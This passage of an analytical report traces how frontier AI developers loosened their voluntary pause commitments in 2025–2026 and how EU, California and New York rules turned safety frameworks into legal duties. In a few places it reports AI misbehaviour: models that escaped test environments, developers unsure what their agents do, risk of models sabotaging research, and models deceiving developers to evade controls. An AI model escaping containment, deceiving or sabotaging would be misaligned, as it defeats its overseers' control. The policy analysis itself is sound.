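While California and Delaware were gaining leverage over OpenAI, the US federal government was giving up most of its limited leverage over AI developers. President Trump repealed the 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025. Three weeks later France hosted the AI Action Summit, the next in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Vice President JD Vance told delegates in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing declaration. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on threats such as weapons and cyberattacks rather than bias. In June the Trump administration turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which it presented as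 a point of contact for industry.

Developers lost fewer obligations than this suggests. The executive order had required the makers of the largest models to report on their training and share safety test results, but it had never required anyone to pause or publish a framework. Both institutes continued to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic by agreement. Companies' expectations changed more. In 2024 a developer might reasonably have thought that governments would soon require every company to do what it had promised voluntarily, so an expensive promise would put it at a disadvantage for only a year or two. After the Paris summit, it had to consider that its competitors might not have to do the same.

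### What slipped in 2025

Companies loosened or missed a series of commitments in the first half of the year:

| Month | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | Six Seoul signatories | Missed the deadline for a framework and still had none in December |
| February | Google DeepMind | Wrote that its use of safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones |
| March | Google | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card |
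| March | Anthropic | Dropped a promise to define its tests one safety level ahead |
| April | OpenAI | Allowed itself to relax safeguards in response to a competitor |
| May | xAI | Missed its own deadline for finishing its framework |
| May | Anthropic | Excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves its security had to stop |

More companies had a framework by the end of 2025, but some of the leading ones had become easier to comply with.

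Google said its model card was late because the March release was experimental. But it had let the public use the model, and in 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new releases. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of also breaking its Seoul promises. These critics could cite the pledges as a standard, but Google had published the model card months before they complained.

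Anthropic's May change is harder to judge. Its level 3 security standard had made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. On 14 May Anthropic extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders, so the standard no longer required it to protect against theft by them. Later that month it declared that it met the standard. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen because someone got around the filters than because an employee stole the model. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered skilled employees with authorised access, and he thinks stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but it chose the less demanding standard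 just before it had to comply, without giving outsiders a say.

### OpenAI's exception for competitors

OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework on 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarises a clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause is stricter than a similar exception Anthropic gave itself six months earlier, which did not limit how far Anthropic could lower its safeguards.

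Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously refused to release anything above "medium risk". The comparison makes the change look bigger than it was, because the old limit applied only to a model's score after safeguards.

OpenAI also kept a rule for stopping. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The rule is weak in one respect, because specifying safeguards is much quicker than building them, although OpenAI separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. In August 2026,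 according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), preliminary evidence suggested that its upcoming Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's 2025 framework no longer covers persuasion, such as the use of AI to manipulate voters. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm: killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi was unconvinced, and reports in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's own o3 model, when prompted, assessed the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing". Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework, so the political climate cannot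 have determined either company's choice.

OpenAI's safety practices may have changed more than its written framework. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI said it was relying more on automated tests because it now released models more often and needed evaluations that could keep up. Comparing the two frameworks would not show whether testers had less time to find problems.

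### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic had called its old policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 it removed this language and the implied promise to pause. Karnofsky calls this the biggest change in the new version.

Anthropic also dropped a threshold that its models were approaching. It had promised that if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, it would write a case identifying the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it removed the threshold, and the only one left for automated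 research was the next one up, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. This ended the duty to write the case just as it was about to apply. The practical loss may have been small, because Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, which cover some of the same ground.

Anthropic turned the future security requirements in its policy into recommendations for the whole industry. The main recommendation is security at roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop states from stealing model weights. Anthropic now promises to promote this standard through its example, research and lobbying, but it does not promise to reach it alone. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal.

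Anthropic kept the safeguards already in operation. It promised that its filters against chemical and biological weapons requests would remain at least as strong as the originals, and that it would maintain its controls on access and security. Staff can still report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic still may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. An outside firm continues to check about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures.

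The new version requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. The reports also cover models that only Anthropic's staff can use, if those models pose significant extra risks. If Anthropic's case for proceeding rests heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must also publish the roadmap of safety goals, but missing those goals does not break the policy.

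Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model meets the first condition. Karnofsky defends this high threshold on the grounds that reviewers would see very sensitive information and that few organisations are both qualified and free of ties to the company. He concedes that the threshold should ideally be lower and says it is this high partly because time was short. Anthropic was already running trial reviews that the policy did not require.

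Two duties to delay survived, both limited to models capable of dramatically speeding up research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It must also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Neither duty applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably the most likely situation and the one where Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if others did not follow, but now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

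### Four revisions from April to July 2026

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months. Readers had complained that parts of version 3.0 were unclear, and on 2 April Anthropic responded with version 3.1, which states that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. By July the policy also said that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when no rule required it. Outside comment therefore changed the wording, but neither statement commits Anthropic to pausing.

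Version 3.2, on 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. This is the most substantial of the four revisions because it lets someone other than Anthropic's managers start a review that the policy would not otherwise require. The power resembles the vetoes that protected equality bodies in eastern Europe, although the Trust cannot use it to stop a release. Anthropic did not explain the change, which came two months after critics attacked the narrow conditions for outside review.

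On 26 May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.0 had covered models that significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert support. Under version 3.3, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, which sounds harder to reach. But the weapon now has to threaten only damage comparable to that of Covid-19, rather than "far beyond" it, which may make the threshold easier to reach in that respect.

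The revision of 8 July reduced employees' promised access to the unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised to show them to all staff with ordinary clearance, and had presented this as a check, because employees could object if the public version hid too much. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, which is still a large group but one the company can choose, and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. It cites the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

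In the same revision, Anthropic changed its definition of a dramatic speed-up in research for the second time since February. The definition determines when outside review and the duties to delay apply. It would now exclude a case in which AI tools greatly accelerated Anthropic's research but other factors slowed it, leaving overall progress steady. The company says it wants to detect the start of rapid self-improvement and has found this difficult to define. This is believable because the concept is new and vague. But when a company changes a threshold that its models are approaching, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is making the threshold more accurate or moving it so that the models don't reach it.

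### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. It admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also argued that the higher safety levels might be impossible to reach alone. It cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have formally kept the pause commitment by defining its future levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

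Anthropic still could not tell when a model had become dangerous. Its laboratory trial had not settled the question, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Karnofsky calls this a "grey zone", in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. He expects it to last a long time, and thinks a company that paused during it would look alarmist and encourage its competitors' investors.

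This argument works if Anthropic would pause to persuade governments and rivals, because ambiguous evidence does make a pause less useful for that purpose. But if it would pause to avoid causing a catastrophe itself, ambiguous evidence is a reason to stop. The 2024 version had at least treated ambiguity as a reason for stronger safeguards.

Karnofsky defends the policy by drawing on his experience of running it. He believes that without something like it, Anthropic would not have made its weapons filters nearly so hard to defeat. The filters needed cooperation from teams with different managers and priorities, including engineers, staff who handled complaints from blocked customers, and partners who sold access to the models. Having a public goal settled arguments about whether the work deserved the teams' time. He is less sure that the policy helped security, and worries that concentrating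 on preventing the theft of model weights drew effort away from many ordinary improvements.

In his account, the next level worked badly because nobody saw a way to reach it. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible route to the required security in that time without something close to a pause, possibly lasting years. Staff could gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope. He compares this to a runner who goes faster when aiming for a personal best than for a world record. He thinks embarrassment, annoyed bosses and poor performance reviews can still get staff to meet the roadmap's goals, but admits nobody yet knows whether these pressures will push staff as hard as the threat of a halt did.

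Karnofsky also rejects the idea that Anthropic should have waited until it needed its exception for competitors. He argues that using the exception at the last moment would have shown other developers that they could scrap a commitment without consequence as soon as it became inconvenient. He is married to Anthropic's president, so his family has a large financial interest in the company's freedom to continue. That is a reason to check his claims against the accounts that several colleagues and critics have given.

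### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky says that he and METR never designed these policies to bring about a voluntary pause. He points out that METR's original 2023 proposal included an exception for companies whose competitors rushed ahead. Some of his colleagues had described Anthropic's policy very differently. In a 2023 exchange quoted by thezvi, a critic complained that the policy did not specify when the company would pause. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Hubinger's post *RSPs are pauses done right* describes companies that "get blocked on scaling" until they can show that a potentially dangerous model is safe.

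Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". Some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the models from state hackers. Another commenter argued that people had chosen careers because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly little specific evidence of who had promised what to whom, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding commitment. Hubinger answered that he had only said where the lines were and had not claimed that the company would never move them.

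The written record supports a judgement between these positions. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so rewriting it did not break its terms. But in 2026 Anthropic removed the general rule instead of using its exception for competitors, and so allowed itself to cross a threshold before any competitor had. People who had relied on its employees' descriptions of the policy had good reason to feel misled, and several of those employees were senior enough to know how others understood what they said.

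Even the harshest critics mostly do not think Anthropic should have kept the rule. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and said the company should never have published it, but he also said that people who break promises should still be held accountable. thezvi thinks announcing the retreat in advance was better than changing the rule just before a release. He concludes that the company now offers only statements of intent, and that the public can decide whether to trust them.

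Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but viewed it more favourably after closer study. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could keep the rule and pause, at the risk of falling behind. It could keep the rule and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its own model added little danger even when that was untrue. Or it could drop the rule openly and publish more, which they prefer. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought it had given up less than others believed.

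They also say that extra publishing cannot make up for losing a simple rule that any journalist could check, because the new documents require expert readers. A company that released a model in violation of its own pause rule would have caused a scandal and perhaps drawn in regulators. It would attract much less attention by stating in a Risk Report that the danger is unacceptable but that it will proceed anyway.

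The old rule had also discouraged Anthropic from finding its models dangerous, although Karnofsky does not believe the company made unreasonable calls as a result. The new version reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a finding that a model can dramatically speed up research still triggers burdensome duties. A law or an independent judge could have addressed the problem without abolishing the pause, by taking decisions about thresholds away from the company that stood to lose from them.

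### Pause commitments at the four companies

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause, though the four cases are rather different.

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later change | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or release until required safeguards are ready (2023) | Exception for competitors (2024); general rule removed (2026) | Duty to delay in two narrow situations |
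| OpenAI | No release above medium risk after safeguards; no further development at critical risk (2023) | Exception for competitors (2025) | Halt at the Critical level until it specifies safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold, or take other measures, if safeguards are not ready (2024) | Safeguards may depend on what other developers do (2025) | Safeguards linked to thresholds, with no unconditional promise |
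| Meta | Stop developing a model that poses a critical risk (2025) | The institute reports a weakening but its summary names no clause | Conditions for halting in METR's 2025 comparison |

The finding fits Anthropic best, because the company removed a general rule and says so. OpenAI weakened its rule by adding the exception, but "voided" would be wrong because the text still contains a plain instruction to halt. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) also said, in a separate document on how it complies with new laws, that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

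Google DeepMind's promise was weaker from the start, because its first framework already allowed it to take other measures, such as more precise tests, instead of pausing. It later weakened the promise further by making its safeguards depend on its competitors' behaviour. The institute adds that it is unclear which body at Google could stop a release without the agreement of its top executives. Even a clear rule would have little effect if only the people who want to release the model could apply it.

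The evidence is weakest for Meta. In its December 2025 comparison, METR still found conditions in Meta's framework for halting both development and release, so either Meta weakened them over the next six months or the institute's reviewers judged the same words more severely. In its recommendations, the institute also tells Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreat on pausing, but asks OpenAI and Meta for other improvements. The public record therefore supports one clear withdrawal and two partial ones, but doesn't settle whether Meta withdrew.

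One of the reviewers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, went further, saying companies were planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The companies' policies do not quite support this. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it judges that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and Anthropic must explain why the benefits of proceeding justify the risks. But each company would be judging its own product while competing to sell it.

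### Faded pressure, competition or learning

Judging by the order of events, fading government pressure was probably not the original cause. Anthropic added its exception for competitors in October 2024, before the American election. Google DeepMind made its safeguards conditional on 4 February 2025, only two weeks after the repeal of the executive order, so it had probably written most of the text earlier. OpenAI made a similar change in April. The companies may have copied one another or reacted separately to the same competition, but competition explains this sequence better than a change of government does.

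Executives also cited competition. One at Anthropic told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Companies have an interest in this explanation because it shifts responsibility to their rivals and to governments. Still, a company that stopped for a year would probably lose customers and staff.

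People at Anthropic disagree about the role politics played in the change. Karnofsky said that no new discovery about the prospects for regulation prompted it. Hubinger wrote that the case for the old policy had always depended on governments turning it into law, which had become extremely unlikely. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said that the company had misjudged how favourable the environment for policy and coordination would be. Anthropic's official announcement lists the political climate among its three main reasons.

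These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Karnofsky considers the old requirements unreasonable for a company acting alone, and says that strong political will to slow AI down might have changed his view. Part of what he learned was that governments were not going to help. Of the terms in the inequality for keeping a reform after EU entry, K, the burden of keeping it, matters most here. The burden of Anthropic's existing safeguards was reasonable, and the company kept them. The next level of safeguards could have required a pause, perhaps of years, and no scorecard or bad press could have outweighed that.

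A government could have changed the result without threatening large fines, by holding every serious competitor to the same standard. A pause would then have set Anthropic back far less, because nobody would have overtaken it meanwhile. So weak outside pressure may have mattered mainly because it left K high. This also explains why the retreat came a year after the pressure fell. The lack of government support mattered little until Anthropic's models came close to the thresholds at which the company would have needed it.

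Learning explains why Anthropic kept and extended the parts of the policy that had worked, such as the filters and the public reports, but it cannot explain everything the company left out. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability. Neither promise depends on competitors, requires impossible security or discourages honest testing, so none of Karnofsky's objections to the old rule applies to them. Under stronger pressure, the company might have had to offer something like this in exchange.

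The additions are also weaker evidence of voluntary effort than they look. Williams and Freund note that the Risk Reports resemble reports that California and the European Union were beginning to expect from developers. Anthropic's reports go further in some respects, such as explaining why the company decided to proceed, but it may have written them to prepare for the law as well as to make up for the lost promise.

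No developer faced steady government pressure throughout these eighteen months, so there is no comparison group for these four companies. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 discusses RAND's security levels, laboratory trials and the mood in Washington at length, but does not mention the company's Seoul pledge, which had no exception for competitors. That omission is the best sign of how little this outside benchmark mattered.

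## Company frameworks become legal duties, 2025 to 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Nobody could penalise it for departing from the Seoul pledge, but by then safety frameworks were no longer purely voluntary. California had begun requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The European Union had adopted similar duties that it would start enforcing in August, and New York had passed a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

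State legislators openly built on what companies were already doing. California's legislators wrote in the opening findings of SB 53, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough. The New York State Senate's text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act repeats the point almost word for word.

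The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), explains how they can do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, according to the European Commission (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

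### What the laws require

| | EU AI Act and the Code's safety chapter | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | Those with a model above 10^26 training operations and more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
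| Public documents | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | The framework, plus a report on each new model | Same as California |
| Duty to follow own framework | Yes, for companies that sign the Code | Yes | Yes |
| Changes to the framework | Changelog with reasons; unredacted copy to the EU's AI Office within five business days | Publication of any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | Same as California |
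| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforcer | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Dates | In force August 2025; enforceable from August 2026, or August 2027 for models already on the market by August 2025 | In force January 2026 | In force January 2027 |

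California's central duty is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework must cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of models that only the company's staff use. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. It chooses its own thresholds, and the law sets no minimum safeguard. New York's law requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics, which gives officials slightly more grounds to object.

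The Code goes much further. Signatories must sort dangerous capabilities into measurable tiers, say which safeguards each tier requires, and estimate when their models will reach the next tier. Before releasing a model, they must normally send the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. At least once a year, they must check whether they have followed their framework and record any failures. These checks could expose decoupling that outsiders would otherwise miss, if companies keep honest records and the AI Office asks for them.

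The EU's maximum fine is far larger than California's. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could owe the EU up to €600 million for one breach, while California's maximum is 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company its framework rules cover. Even a one-in-500 chance of the maximum EU fine would cost the larger company more, on average, than paying California's maximum once. The Commission can also restrict access to a model, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In California only the attorney general can sue, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, so the law has little force if the attorney general isn't interested in enforcing it.

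### If a developer deletes a promise to pause

A hypothetical developer is subject to all three laws and has signed the Code. In its framework, it promises not to release a model that can give expert-level help with biological weapons until the model's filters have withstood outside testing. On Monday 1 March 2027, it deletes that promise. Nine days later, a new model reaches that level of capability, and its filters are not ready.

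Under California's SB 53, the company has until 31 March to publish the new framework and a justification. The justification could be that competitors were about to release similar models. No official has to approve the change, and the statute does not say what counts as a good reason. However, the company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it releases the model on 10 March, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment by then. As long as it reports honestly and its new framework permits the release, it has probably complied with the law.

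If the company had left the promise in its framework and released the model anyway, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to $1 million. SB 53 therefore penalizes a company for breaking a promise but lets it withdraw the promise just before it would have to keep it. The statute is also unclear about which version binds the company between 1 March, when it changes the framework, and 31 March, when it must publish the change. A court might well hold the company to the published version, since otherwise a company could release a dangerous model first and reveal the change afterwards.

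New York's law leads to the same result, with the same 30-day period. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the Department of Financial Services as having broad authority to make rules. The department could perhaps use that authority to specify what a justification must contain.

In Europe, the company must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the unredacted framework by 8 March. It also remains bound by a rule in the Code (Samwald et al.) that it cannot delete. Under this rule, a signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the severe risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, assess the model again and, where necessary, keep it off the market. The rule makes no exception for what competitors do.

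The company could still change its definition of acceptable risk, but it would have to justify the new definition, leave a margin for errors in its tests, and explain to the AI Office why the model meets the definition. Officials who were not persuaded could evaluate the model themselves and demand corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Code is voluntary, so any fine would have to be for breaching the Act.

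The California and New York laws thus preserve the duty to have, publish and follow a framework, whatever it promises. The Code also preserves some of the substance of a pause commitment, though the company judges first whether the rule applies. None of the three laws lets an outsider veto changes in advance, a power that protected some equality bodies in eastern Europe. The public might learn about the deletion mainly through California's law, because the Code requires only a summary of the framework and lets companies leave out sensitive information.

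Anthropic gave its reasons when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it would have met the deadline in California's SB 53 if the law applied to that policy. It is unclear whether the law did apply. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, and it described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. But SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy counts too. If voluntary policies do not count, a developer could break a promise in one without violating its legal duty to follow its framework.

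Anthropic had also signed the Code, so rewriting its own framework did not cancel its promise to the EU to proceed only with models whose risks it judged acceptable. However, the EU could not yet enforce that promise when version 3.0 of the framework came out.

### Effects on insiders and on the wording of promises

SB 53 protects some insiders in a way that the pledges and scorecards did not. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a violation of the law to the attorney general, and a developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A safety engineer who sees colleagues skipping a promised test can now tell her manager that this breaks the law, which should carry more weight than saying it breaks company policy.

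Whether an employee has a violation to report depends on how specific the framework is. She has one if the company skips a test that the framework promises before every release, but probably not if the framework says only that the company "may consider" testing. Employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot count them. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised annual figures, which may show whether employees are using the protection but probably not whether it changed a decision.

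The Code covers two complaints that OpenAI's safety staff had been unable to tie to any outside standard. It requires management to oversee the allocation of appropriate people, money, information and computing power to those responsible for managing severe risks. The Superalignment team could have cited this requirement, although it sets no minimum amounts. A company also meets the Code's rules on responsibilities if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk management does not also run research or product development. OpenAI's decision to put research and safety under one vice president does not prove a breach, since another executive might do the monitoring and the Code allows other arrangements.

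Making companies liable for their own promises may also discourage them from promising much. A developer that writes "we will pause" risks a fine that a developer with a vaguer policy does not. Lawyers might advise a company to move its firmest promises into a voluntary document or leave them out. Anthropic's two frameworks would fit this explanation, but the company may instead have wanted a stable document for regulators and another that it could revise quickly. Stelling and colleagues found plenty of vague wording before SB 53 took effect, so the law cannot have caused all of it. Comparing frameworks from before and after January 2026 would help show whether the law has made them vaguer.

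The Code reduces this incentive by requiring specific content from every signatory. SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks but does not require their safeguards to be equally strong, so a cautious developer could still fall behind a careless one.

### What companies did as the deadlines approached

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list.

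Signing the Code does not guarantee that the public can see a company's safety framework. Mistral signed but had published no framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it in July 2026. The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and does not always require publication. The institute's reviewers also found that xAI's framework did not tie release decisions to test results in the way the Code calls for, but xAI may have given the AI Office more than it published.

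Legal deadlines seem to have prompted more work on safety frameworks than scorecards did, judging by the five companies that published or updated their frameworks as the deadlines approached. In November 2025, METR issued a template that marked which passages came from the Code and which from SB 53. With it, a company could cover both sets of rules with much less effort. That is useful for compliance, but it makes a new framework weaker evidence that the company's managers care about safety.

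Anthropic backed SB 53 in September 2025. It preferred federal rules but said AI would not stop developing while Washington sought a consensus, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Anthropic already had a framework, so it had to change less to comply than competitors without one. This gave it a commercial reason to support the law, but such a law can also spread one company's reform to others. OpenAI and some other companies raised concerns about the bill.

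### Enforcement by December 2026

The AI Office made its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, less than a month after gaining its powers. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Companies must answer these requests, and the Commission can fine them for incomplete or misleading answers.

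On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, which would limit what a reporting duty can reveal, because developers can report only incidents they have noticed.

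The Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies, perhaps starting in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far sent only requests for information. The AI Act's research exemptions might complicate a case about internal tests, but the sources thought the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk.

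Limited resources may slow the AI Office. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office also has an independent scientific panel of 60 experts and a tool for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

Fining American companies also carries a political risk. When the European Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price". Researchers and campaign groups, including SaferAI, urged the Commission to use its powers early, arguing that companies would judge from the first few months whether penalties were credible. They want strict enforcement, but their argument fits the EU's experience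 in Bulgaria and Romania, where penalties it hardly used had little effect.

SB 53 does not fit the Hugging Face incident well. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk (a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, except during a test designed to provoke such deception. A developer might therefore never have to tell California about a break-in that hurts nobody and costs less than $1 billion. The Code gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. Attorney General Bonta's November lawsuit over the incident rests on general state laws, not SB 53.

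### Attempts to loosen the rules

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that discouraged states from regulating AI and sought a uniform national policy. Supporters of a single policy argue that companies should not have to follow different rules in each state. The order threatened SB 53, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, said it was "absurd" for the federal government to leave AI unregulated and tell the states to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

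New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. She said it would create a "unified benchmark" with California, as Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Matching laws weaken the complaint about conflicting state rules, at least for these two states. But companies kept pressing for a lighter federal approach, and in late September 2026 executives of leading AI companies met Trump and endorsed a policy that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Congress could override the state laws, which would leave developers with only the duties in the federal law. SB 53 was still in force that September, and neither the order nor the meeting had removed any of its duties.

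The EU amended the AI Act to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates, so the delay did not affect developers' safety frameworks.

Lawmakers cut more from these laws during drafting than opponents have cut since. An early version of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits, from 2030, of whether a company had substantially followed its own safety protocol, but the final law does not. Hochul opened negotiations on the RAISE Act by proposing to replace it with nearly the exact text of SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators won back some stricter terms, but the final act leaves out third-party audits and whistleblower protections, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute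 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports.

California returned to audits in September 2026, when it adopted a law that sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law. Another new law creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Auditors could make it harder for a developer to ignore its own framework without anyone noticing. But an auditor checking compliance with SB 53 would have to pass a company that faithfully followed a weak framework.

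## Pressure returns, April to December 2026

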